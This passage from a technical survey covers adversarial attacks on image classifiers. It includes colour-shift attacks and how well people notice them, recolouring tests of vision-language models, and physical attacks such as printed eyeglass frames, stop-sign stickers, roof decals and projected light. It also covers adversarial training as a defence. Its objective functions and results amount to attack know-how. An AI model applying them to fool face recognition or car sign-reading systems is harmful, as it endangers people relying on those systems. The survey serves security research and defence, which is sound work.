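Shamsabadi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that compares a network's probabilities before and after filtering and raises an alarm if they change too much. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on ordinary pictures, it caught 95% of attacks that used an early form of PGD on a ResNet-50 scene classifier, but only 25% of ColorFool's.

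A smooth colour change may fail after filtering if it has only just crossed the decision boundary. When Agarla and Cavallaro attacked ResNet-18 and then applied a median filter, NCF's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 92.1%, while ColorFool's fell from 93.0% to 60.0% and GLoFool-T's from 99.6% to 70.2%. All three make broad colour changes, but ColorFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight disturbance can restore the correct label.

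Yuan and colleagues report that some filters help their attack, but the filters probably just made the classifier worse in general. NCF pictures made on Inception v3 fooled VGG-19 57.7% of the time, which rose to 62.6% after JPEG compression and to 73.5% after ComDefend, a network that compresses pictures to remove adversarial noise. VGG-19's error rate on unaltered pictures rose by similar amounts, from 11.4% to 17.4% with JPEG and to 28.2% with ComDefend. Converting the pictures to greyscale lowered NCF's success rate to 37.9%, even though it raised VGG-19's error rate on unaltered pictures to 26.7%.

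### Three standards for going unnoticed

Papers on colour attacks call their pictures "imperceptible", "natural" or "realistic", often without separating three different standards.

| Standard | What a viewer would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Is this picture the same as the original? |
| Natural on its own | Does this look like an ordinary, unedited photograph? |
| Still recognisable | What object does this picture show? |

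A white car recoloured blue fails the first standard but may pass the other two. A lemon recoloured a convincing orange looks natural, but a viewer may no longer call it a lemon. A frog with purple skin clearly looks edited, but is still recognisable as a frog.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an altered picture doesn't need to be indistinguishable from the original in practice, because viewers rarely have the original for comparison. They aim instead for pictures that are "non-suspicious". This is a sensible goal for someone who posts a disguised holiday photograph. But when testing whether a classifier makes mistakes that people would not, it only matters that people can still recognise what the picture shows.

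### What the automatic measures compare

Several measures compare the altered picture with its original, so they are mainly relevant to whether people can tell the two apart. LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network, compares their features at several layers, and combines the differences with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It accounts for texture and structure, but relies on features from the same kind of network that the attacks fool.

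CIEDE2000 is a refined version of Delta E. The simplest version exaggerates differences between vivid colours, and CIEDE2000 corrects for this with separate weights for differences in lightness, vividness and hue. For example, two reds about 60 units from grey that differ only in vividness, by 7.4 units, have a simple Delta E of 7.4 but a CIEDE2000 difference of about 2. Neither formula takes into account which object is being recoloured, so turning a grey car blue gives the same result as turning a grey cat the same blue.

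Agarla and Cavallaro used the simple version of Delta E. In their main comparison, every attack had an average Delta E above 21, even GLoFool-Q, which they had tuned for quality. People comparing colours side by side can notice a difference of about 2, so none of these attacks produces images that are nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

The similarity score HaarPSI gave a different ranking. It depends largely on local edges, which can remain almost unchanged even when every colour is wrong. On ResNet-18, the random hue attack scored best, at 0.64, despite an average Delta E of 35. GLoFool-Q had the smallest Delta E, 22, but a HaarPSI of only 0.56.

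No-reference measures use only the altered picture. The most common in this field is NIMA, a network trained on people's ratings of photographs to predict how highly they would rate a new one. This comes closer to measuring naturalness, but a striking photograph can score well even if its colours are impossible. On ImageNet, unaltered pictures scored 5.23 and ColorFool's scored 5.23 to 5.24. The version of ColorFool that could give any region any colour scored 5.23 to 5.25, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe its colours as unrealistic. NIMA evidently can't detect unrealistic colours, which ColorFool was designed to avoid.

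### What people said

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv with 598 online workers. Each trial showed a pair of pictures for three seconds, and the worker picked the realistic one. If nobody could tell an altered picture from its original, workers would choose each about half the time. The short viewing time favours the attacker, because workers may miss odd colours in a small area that they would notice with more time.

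Zhao and colleagues instead asked workers to compare two altered versions of a photograph, shown below the original. The workers imagined sharing the picture on social media and chose the more visually acceptable version. The study used 222 photographs that all four attacks in the comparison could alter successfully. Some trials showed two identical altered pictures to check attention. The researchers kept judgements from 262 of the 346 participants, using the ten most reliable workers for each photograph. The table gives the result for each pair of attacks.

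| Preferred attack | Other attack | Share of choices for the preferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | ColorFool | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | ColorFool | 69.7% |
| cAdv | AdvCF | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | AdvCF | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | ColorFool | 60.1% |
| cAdv | ReColorAdv | 55.7% |

ColorFool lost every comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that it gave unrealistic colours to objects outside its four sensitive categories, and left visible errors where the segmentation had missed an outline. cAdv changed smaller areas. People preferred AdvCF to cAdv when AdvCF's colours happened to suit the scene.

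These preferences contradict the NIMA scores. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, ColorFool scored higher than cAdv and ReColorAdv on the NIMA scales for both technical and aesthetic quality. The two papers used different attack strengths, so the comparison is not exact, but it is a good reason not to treat a NIMA score as evidence that people will find a picture natural.

The study by Zhao and colleagues can only rank the attacks, so images from an attack that won every comparison could still look edited to everyone. The ranking could also change if the attacks were stronger or weaker.

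*How Real Is Real?* (2024) reviews papers on unrestricted attacks and finds that few of them test their pictures on people, and that none of these tests gave statistically significant results. A small study that finds no difference between real and altered pictures is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart, because it may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

In *SCOOTER*, which continued this work, Fazlija and colleagues therefore decided in advance that an attack would count as imperceptible only if people's ratings of altered pictures stayed within 0.2 points of those for real ones. From more than 30,000 ratings, they found that people could easily tell real pictures from those altered by unrestricted attacks. This is the strongest evidence available on the question, and it goes against the claims in many of the attack papers. People who know that some pictures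 are fake probably look harder than someone scrolling through photographs, so casual viewers may miss more.

### When colour is part of the class

Some ImageNet classes depend partly on colour, so recolouring an object can change its correct label, as with the green lizard turned brown. Yuan and colleagues illustrate NCF with an example image of a great egret, a white heron. ImageNet also has a class for the little blue heron, so if an attack turned the egret slate blue, "little blue heron" would be a reasonable answer.

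Mistakes of this kind inflate the success rate. If an attack changes the label on 90% of lemon pictures, but people would say a third of those altered pictures show oranges, it has produced real adversarial examples for only 60% of the lemon pictures.

ColorFool's safeguards do not address this. They protect sky and grass, whose colours viewers know well but which are rarely the labelled object in an ImageNet picture. A lemon falls under "everything else" and may take any colour. NCF's library is too coarse because it sorts colours into 150 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a colour that is natural for some animal may be wrong for the species in the picture. cAdv should do better where its colouring network has learned that an object nearly always has one colour, though that depends on its training data.

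The questions that Bhattad et al. and Zhao et al. asked participants would not reveal the problem either, because an orange lemon can look realistic and acceptable to share. A direct test would show people the altered picture without its label, ask them to name the object, and count only the pictures for which they still gave the original class.

### Vision-language models and recoloured objects

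Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, avoid this difficulty by asking questions whose answers do not depend on colour. They took 493 pictures with multiple-choice questions and recoloured each in three ways: the whole picture, only the object in the question, or only the largest unrelated region. Each way used hue shifts of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the colour wheel, giving nine altered versions of each picture. People removed pictures where the change looked unnatural or was too slight to matter. A model scores a point for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine altered versions.

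| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, told to reason step by step | 73.6% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 80.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |

Liang and colleagues tested 32 models, and the larger ones generally did better. GPT-4o did worse than many small open models, but gained nearly 24 points when it reasoned before answering. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model more confident in the correct answer.

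These scores understate how often models answer correctly, because a single wrong answer out of ten loses the point. If a model answered each version correctly 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score about 48%, close to GPT-4o's result. A model also loses the point for getting the original image wrong, so the score reflects ordinary mistakes as well as sensitivity to colour. Liang and colleagues give no human score for this task.

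All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The hue shifts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging colours on each object would probably find more errors.

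## Attacks that must survive printing, lighting and cameras

A recoloured image file reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker saved it, but printing and lighting both change the colours of a printed object, and the camera sees it from a distance and at an angle. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network every time when they could change any pixel on a face, with an average change of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. But they found that printing and scanning a perturbation changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, which would overwhelm such a small change. Physical attackers therefore make large changes in a small area, and add terms to the objective to account for the limits of printers and cameras.

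### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned fronts for eyeglass frames, at about $0.22 each. The mask was the outline of the frames, which cover about 6.5% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack had two possible goals: dodging, where the network takes the wearer for anyone else, and impersonation, where it has to name one particular person. For impersonation, the attack looks for the change r to the frames that minimises

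(sum over photographs x of L(x + r, t)) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here t is the person to impersonate and L is the loss for that person. Summing over about 30 photographs of the wearer makes the pattern work across small changes of pose. The attack also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses slip. The constants κ₁ and κ₂, set to 0.15 and 0.25, weight two penalties.

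TV is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = sum over pixels (i, j) of √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

The total variation of a single row of pixels is the sum of the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 and the even ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 both have a total variation of 1. Penalising total variation therefore discourages fine speckle, which a camera would not capture accurately, but still allows a few sharp edges.

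NPS is the non-printability score. If P is the set of colours that the printer can produce, a pixel of colour p̂ scores

NPS(p̂) = product over all p in P of |p̂ − p|

and the penalty adds up the scores of all the pixels. A printable colour scores zero, because one of the distances is zero. With printable greys of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, a pixel of 0.55 scores 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.004, and a white pixel scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08.

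To find P, the set of printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30. The penalty multiplies a colour's distances from these 30, which makes it very uneven. A colour 0.5 away from all 30 would score about one billionth, while a colour 1 away from all of them would score 1, so the penalty mainly discourages extreme colours. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so before printing, the researchers replaced each colour with the one whose printed version came closest to it.

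Three of the researchers then wore the frames to attack two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. The table gives the share of photographs on which each attack succeeded.

| Wearer | Ten people: dodging | Ten people: impersonation | 143 people: dodging | 143 people: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 100% | 16.2% |
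| C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with frames of normal size, perhaps because C was the only person wearing glasses in its training photographs. C's figures for that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture.

An access-control system can also refuse any match below a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.85 on the smaller network, the success rates of the three impersonations fell to 48.5%, 75.0% and zero. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since the wearers stood indoors at a fixed distance with neutral expressions. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) later used generator networks to design the frames, and reports that the new frames worked more reliably and were less conspicuous.

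### Stickers on road signs

A car sees a road sign from many distances and angles, and in changing light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers to work across these conditions. Their attack minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + (average over pictures xᵢ of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t))

where M is the mask, δ is the change, and t is now the target class. The function Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in picture xᵢ. The last term is an expectation over transformation, as for universal patches, but many of the pictures are photographs of a real sign at different distances, angles and light levels. Eykholt and colleagues added these because synthetic rotations and brightness changes may miss physical effects.

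"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" chooses its mask, the region of the sign that the attack may change, in two stages. It first runs the attack on the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. It then puts a mask shaped to look like graffiti over those places and runs the attack again with an L2 penalty.

The table gives the share of pictures in which the network classified a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. LISA-CNN was trained to recognise 17 types of American road sign. GTSRB-CNN was a network for classifying German signs, which Eykholt and colleagues had retrained to include American stop signs.

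| Attack | Network | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes printed over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure from the stationary tests covers 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand, to match the pictures used to design the stickers. With partly random crops, the sticker attack made LISA-CNN output the target class 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the rates were 60% and 100%.

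The method also worked on Inception v3, an ordinary image classifier. The model labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in nine of ten positions.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) hides the patch at the edge of the sign. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and a generator network fills a thin ring along it. The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average and leaves the number or symbol visible. The objective includes total variation and a colour penalty of max(0, ΔE − 12), where ΔE is the CIELAB distance between the average colour of the ring and that of the area around it. Because the penalty compares only averages, it can miss alternating red and green dots, whose average can be nearly the same as that of a dull yellow sign. Total variation and a separate limit on saturation have to prevent such patterns.

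On image files, the attack succeeded 80.1% to 92.0% of the time against four networks, including 84.1% against a version of GTSRB-CNN. Ji and colleagues then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The prints fooled GTSRB-CNN 78.3% of the time and the other three networks 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. The drop from 84.1% to 78.3% understates the loss, because the researchers printed pictures that had already succeeded as files, so the fair starting point is close to 100%. Success also fell with distance, even over this short range.

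### Measuring a printer's colours

The non-printability score discourages unprintable colours but does not forbid them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, allowed only colours the printer could produce and measured how much this weakened the attack. They designed roof decals to hide vehicles from a drone overhead. They attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and detectors, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that give the whole picture one label.

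The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ C(T(Π(δ)))

Π first maps the decal δ to an allowed design, much like the projection in PGD. T then warps the design onto the roof, and C applies random changes for ink, surface and lighting. The mask α has soft edges.

Π blurs away detail in the decal that the simulated drone camera would lose. The decal is 2 metres wide and has 256 values across, but each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so the decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the camera's image. Π also restricts the decal to a list of inks and to the layout of an ordinary cargo marking.

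To find the inks, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the colours they requested and the colours they got was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale. Average chroma, a colour's distance from grey in CIELAB, fell from 60.1 to 32.7.

The paper says earlier non-printability scores used a fixed reference palette, but this is not true of Sharif and colleagues, who photographed the output of their own printer. Its new contribution is a comparison of two decals that shared all 17 recorded settings and differed only in the colours they could use. One could use evenly spaced RGB colours (the "colour cube"), and the other only colours from the scanned chart.

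An attack succeeds if the model finds the vehicle in the original picture but misses it once the decal is added. The researchers optimised each decal three times from different random starts. The table gives the average success rates for models on which the two sets of three runs clearly did not overlap, alongside the rate for the unoptimised cargo marking.

| Model | Unoptimised marking | Colour cube | Printer's colours |
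|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS (detector) | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The printer's colours helped the attack on three of the six segmentation networks with a fixed list of classes. They hurt it on CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt describes, and on two of the four detectors. The other models gave no clear result. With three runs each, two sets would separate by chance one time in ten, so we would expect about one of the twelve comparisons to separate. At least seven did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. DeepLabv3's high rates need some caution, because it found only 27% of the vehicles in the original pictures.

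The printer's colours can help the attacker because some of them lie outside the cube. Shrestha and colleagues tested two explanations for this advantage by optimising eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0.

One explanation was that duller colours make the attack more successful. With eight inks, success was 10.3% at half the printer's chroma, 15.1% at the printer's own level, 14.6% at 1.5 times that level and 14.2% at about twice that level. Halving the chroma therefore reduced success, but raising it made no clear difference. The other explanation was that fewer inks make the search easier. Success with 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 inks was 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7% and 12.6%, which shows no trend.

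Hue affected the scores. Three palettes with the same number of inks and about the same lightness and chroma, but random hues, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. This spread is about three times the variation between repeated runs of one design. The researchers conclude that the printer supplies a favourable set of colours, but they do not establish why.

The decals with 3, 5, 16 and 32 inks also used colours from the scanned chart, but they did little better than the colour cube's average of 10.6%. The advantage on SegFormer-B0 may therefore come from the particular eight inks chosen from the chart rather than from the printer's whole colour range. Each of these palettes had only one run, so differences of a few points could be chance.

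### Controls, and what the decals do

The unoptimised marking in the table is a control of the same size as the optimised one. Shrestha and colleagues subtract its success rate from the attack's to get the net success rate. On FCOS, one decal in the printer's colours succeeded 5.3% of the time and the control 4.9%, so optimising the pattern gained the attacker only 0.4 percentage points. Across the detectors, the control's success rate was between half and nine tenths of the attack's. Without the control, a reader would credit the optimised pattern with errors that any sign on the roof would cause.

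A decal's measured success also depends on the control it is compared with. On SegFormer-B0, the ordinary marking hid 0.1% of vehicles, a plain grey square of the same size hid 8.2%, and one of the decals in the printer's colours hid 12.7%. The decal's net success is therefore 12.6 percentage points against the marking and 4.5 against the square.

The older studies lack this comparison. The baseline photographs for the eyeglass attack showed the wearers without the frames, and Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickers with clean signs. Sharif and colleagues mention that when they pasted randomly coloured glasses into pictures, several of the pictures immediately dodged Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. Some of the dodging in their physical tests might therefore have needed no optimisation. Random frames would be far less likely to make a wearer match one chosen person, so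 the impersonation results are stronger evidence that the optimised pattern had an effect.

Shrestha and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to examine how the decals work. The maps of evidence for "vehicle" grew weaker under the decal and did not shift towards it, and the decal itself held at most 6% of the total. They take this as a sign that the decal suppresses evidence instead of attracting the model's attention. This is weaker support than it seems, because a map of evidence for a vehicle would not highlight a decal that counts against one. Pixel counts give more direct evidence. On SegFormer-B0, the decal removed the "vehicle" label from 11.1% of the vehicle pixels it covered but only 1.9% of the others.

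To see why the effect stayed so local, they optimised separate decals for 24 single pictures and compared them with universal ones.

| Decal, tested on the same 24 pictures | Vehicles hidden | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pictures, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| One for all pictures, any pixels | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One per picture, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per picture, any pixels | 100% | 47.0% |

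In this test, requiring the decal to work on every vehicle reduced the attack's success more than requiring it to be printable. In a separate test with a smaller decal, 1.2 metres wide, however, imposing all the realism limits cut success from 4.2% to 0.1%.

The decal also worked less well from greater heights and at wider angles. In simulation, it hid 69.1% of vehicles from SegFormer-B0 at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% above 50 metres, when the camera looked almost straight down. Beyond 60 degrees from vertical, it hid none.

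### From simulation to model cars

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it onto two die-cast model vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph with the decal and one without. A model photographed from close by takes up as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from a drone, so each photograph corresponds to a flying height. In 21 pairs, this height fell within the simulated range. RetinaNet, the only detector used to design the decal, found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

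Zero successes in n independent trials give a 95% upper limit on the true rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.3% for n = 21. The corresponding rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the result does not show that printing made the attack worse. If the true rate were 12.1%, all 21 attempts would still fail about 7% of the time.

Even the 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the limit to 35%. The only success came from the closest distance, which was outside the simulated range. The physical test could not include the segmentation networks, on which the attack had worked best, because the one tried recognised the unaltered model vehicles well enough in only five of 24 photographs.

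### Attacks made with light

Light can change an object's appearance without anyone touching it. *SPAA* (2020) describes a projector attack as a change to the lighting while the objects stay the same. It estimates the result by multiplying the projected picture, a mask of the surfaces that the projector can reach, and a photograph of the scene. In simplified form,

x′ = s ⊙ (a + m ⊙ p)

where s is how much of each colour the surface reflects, a is the existing light, m is the mask and p is the projected light. Suppose a red surface reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue. Projecting red light at a strength of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the red value, but blue light of the same strength adds only 0.05 to the blue value. The surface therefore determines which colours are available at each point, and the projector can brighten a pixel but never darken it.

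Bright surroundings weaken the attack, because the projector then supplies a smaller share of the light. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists scene brightness among the main limits of optical attacks, along with surface material and colour saturation. Projectors and cameras also respond unevenly to different colours and strengths of light. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) found that conventional attacks fail in this setting unless the attacker calibrates for these responses. They built the responses into their optimisation.

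*Projecting Trouble* (Nichols, 2018), an early test, used differential evolution to choose what light to project, as the one-pixel attack does to choose a pixel. The projected light cut a classifier's confidence from 98% to 22% for a flat target and from 89% to 43% for a solid object. But simple light patterns worked nearly as well, so much of the effect may have come from the extra light, just as much of the decals' effect on detectors came from the presence of an object.

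Cameras can detect some infrared light that people cannot see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack that shines this light onto the attacker's face from a small hidden device. It reports a success rate above 70%, which measures how often a search found an adversarial example that infrared light could produce, not how often a person fooled a working system.

An attacker who can reach the camera can put a coloured, partly transparent film or sticker on the lens. Because it is too close to be in focus, it appears as a soft tint in the same place in every picture. If c is the film's colour and α its strength, an affected pixel x becomes (1 − α) · x + α · c. The attacker can therefore choose the tint and roughly where it falls, but cannot add fine detail.

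A shadow is even simpler, because it darkens everything inside one outline by about the same factor. Ji and colleagues compared a shadow attack with their edge patch on image files of traffic signs. The shadow attack was about as successful as the patch on ResNet18, but its average change per pixel was three times as large (19.1 against 6.3).

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, shine a single coloured triangle onto the scene. Nine numbers describe it: two for the centre of a circle, one for the circle's radius, three for the corners' positions around the circle, and three for the colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates,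 searches for the triangle that minimises

log(probability of the true label) − (entropy of all the probabilities)

The second term rewards spreading the probability over many labels. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP on 300 digitally altered photographs. ITA is an earlier lighting attack on vision-language models.

| Model | No attack | Shadow | ITA | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
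| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 51% | 11% |

The altered pictures also reduced the accuracy of models that answer questions, from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6.

For the physical version, Zhao, Hu and colleagues put a paper cut-out and a coloured plastic sheet in front of a torch. They measured the sheet's colour through the target camera and started the search from that colour. They then filmed objects in clips of five to seven seconds. Some videos fooled the models, and in one case a model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. But they report success rates only for individual videos and pick out frames in which the attack worked, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how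 often it works.

The digital results probably overstate what a torch can do. The digital triangle is half transparent and can be any colour. If it blends with the picture in the usual way, a black triangle would darken a white wall by half, which a torch cannot do.

### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these attacks targeted networks that the researchers had trained or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack worked without access to the system's internals, and the printed signs fooled it consistently in real driving.

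*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale measurement of published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but these results did not generalise to the rest, and overall success was much lower than the original papers suggest.

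The researchers think one major reason is spatial memorisation, in which the car stores the location of a sign once it has recognised it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign then has to prevent recognition in every frame. If an attack had an independent 95% chance of working on each frame, it would hide the sign in all of 20 frames only 36% of the time. Success rates per frame, such as the 84.8% that Eykholt and colleagues reported, can therefore greatly overstate how often a car would miss a sign.

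Memory can help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one mistake may be enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested such attacks, made with a text-to-image model, on production cars. The researchers drove each car past the fake sign ten times per scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. All the drives took place on a sunny afternoon, and the test did not record whether the cars braked.

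### How well digital results predict physical ones

An attack that fails digitally, where the attacker controls every pixel, will probably also fail when printed, provided the search was good. Digital success is a much weaker guide to how a printed attack will perform. In digital tests, the eyeglass frames achieved every impersonation on the ten-person and 143-person networks. With printed frames, success rates ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and target.

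Digital tests may not identify the best physical attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared patches on a vehicle with patches placed around it. Patches around the vehicle worked best in digital tests, but a different placement worked best in physical ones. The printed patches still significantly weakened the detectors. Other studies of aerial images, reviewed by Shrestha and colleagues, have reached different conclusions about how well patches transfer. Du and colleagues found that their patches worked on real cars, while Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work had suggested.

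Simulating the printer, the viewing angle and the camera's resolution makes a digital test more realistic, but there is little evidence on how accurate the simulations are. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 usable pairs of photographs to distinguish their simulated rate of 12.1% from zero. Until researchers run tests of that size, a digital success rate is best treated as a rough upper limit for the same model and placement. It is a poor guide to what a complete car will do, because the car combines many pictures before it acts.

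## What training against one kind of attack does for the others

The most common defence against all of these attacks is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures labelled with their correct classes. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, training looks for the network that minimises

average over training pictures of ( maximum of L(x′, y) over all x′ in T(x) )

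Each training step runs an attack on the current network, usually a few steps of PGD, to alter a batch of pictures, and then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the altered pictures. Every batch needs a new attack because the network keeps changing. With seven steps of PGD, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

Before training, the developer has to choose T(x), the set of changes to defend against, but an attacker can use changes outside that set. The value of the defence therefore depends on how well robustness to one set of changes carries over to others.

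### Recolouring, faint noise and warping

Laidlaw and Feizi trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 against their recolouring attack, L∞ noise of 8/255, StAdv (an attack that warps the picture by shifting pixels slightly), and every combination of the three. They tested each network against every attack. The table shows some of the results, with the recolouring done in the CIELUV colour space.

| Trained against | No attack | Recolouring | Noise | Warping | All three together |
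|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Warping | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three together | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Noise, using TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

Training on noise helped a lot against recolouring, but training on recolouring hardly helped against noise. Laidlaw and Feizi say that robustness carries over between these two attacks because both change pixels in place, whereas warping moves them. This explanation does not account for why the benefit is mostly in one direction.

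The linear model from earlier suggests a reason. Suppose six pixels form three same-coloured pairs, each with weights 5 and −5. A colour function must change both pixels of a pair by the same amount, so it cannot change the score, and training against recolouring need not shrink these weights. Noise of 0.1 per pixel can change the score by 0.1 × 30 = 3, and training against noise does shrink the weights. The sum of the weights on pixels of one colour can never be larger than the sum of their absolute values, so a linear model that withstands noise of a given size also withstands recolouring of that size.

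The recolouring attack had about three times the noise attack's budget in RGB, but cancellation can offset this advantage. If the weights have random signs, cancellation across nine pixels of the same colour is enough to cut the attacker's power to about a third.

This argument does not explain why the network trained on noise withstood recolouring better than the one trained on recolouring itself (50.6% against 45.8%, and 74.9% against 43.5% in RGB). Training directly on an attack should work at least as well as training on a different one, so the recolouring training was probably less effective than it could have been. Similarly, a network trained on recolouring and noise together kept 5.2% accuracy against that combination, while the network trained on noise alone kept 8.9%. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary pictures, and the networks trained on combinations that included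 recolouring stayed accurate on those, so they may have learned to classify ordinary pictures and little else.

The results also come from one small network and one set of budgets. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured 53.5% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 trained against the same noise budget, compared with 30.6% here. Better-trained networks might show a different pattern.

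TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on the worst altered version of it. The TRADES network was trained only on noise, but it withstood warping as well as the network trained on warping. It was also a larger type of network, a WideResNet, so the training method may not fully explain this result.

Combining the attacks still reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. If the three attacks succeeded independently of one another, the model would classify about 12% of pictures correctly under all three made separately. The combination lowered accuracy further, probably because it can produce pictures that none of the three can produce alone.

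### Training on rectangles

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether small-norm defences help against the eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers from the previous section. They added the frames and stickers digitally instead of printing them, which makes the attacker's task easier.

They also proposed training on a simpler attack, an optimised rectangle:

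1. Slide a grey rectangle over the picture and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and fill it using PGD, with a very large budget or none.
3. Train the network on the result.

A faster version first ranks the positions by the size of the gradient inside the rectangle and tries only the best few. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture and 5% of a sign picture.

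The table compares this with two small-norm defences. One is adversarial training that starts with faint noise and doubles the budget in stages up to 16/255. The other is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The face results are for universal patches of two sizes.

| Defence | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, patch covering 5% | Faces, patch covering 15% |
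|---|---|---|---|
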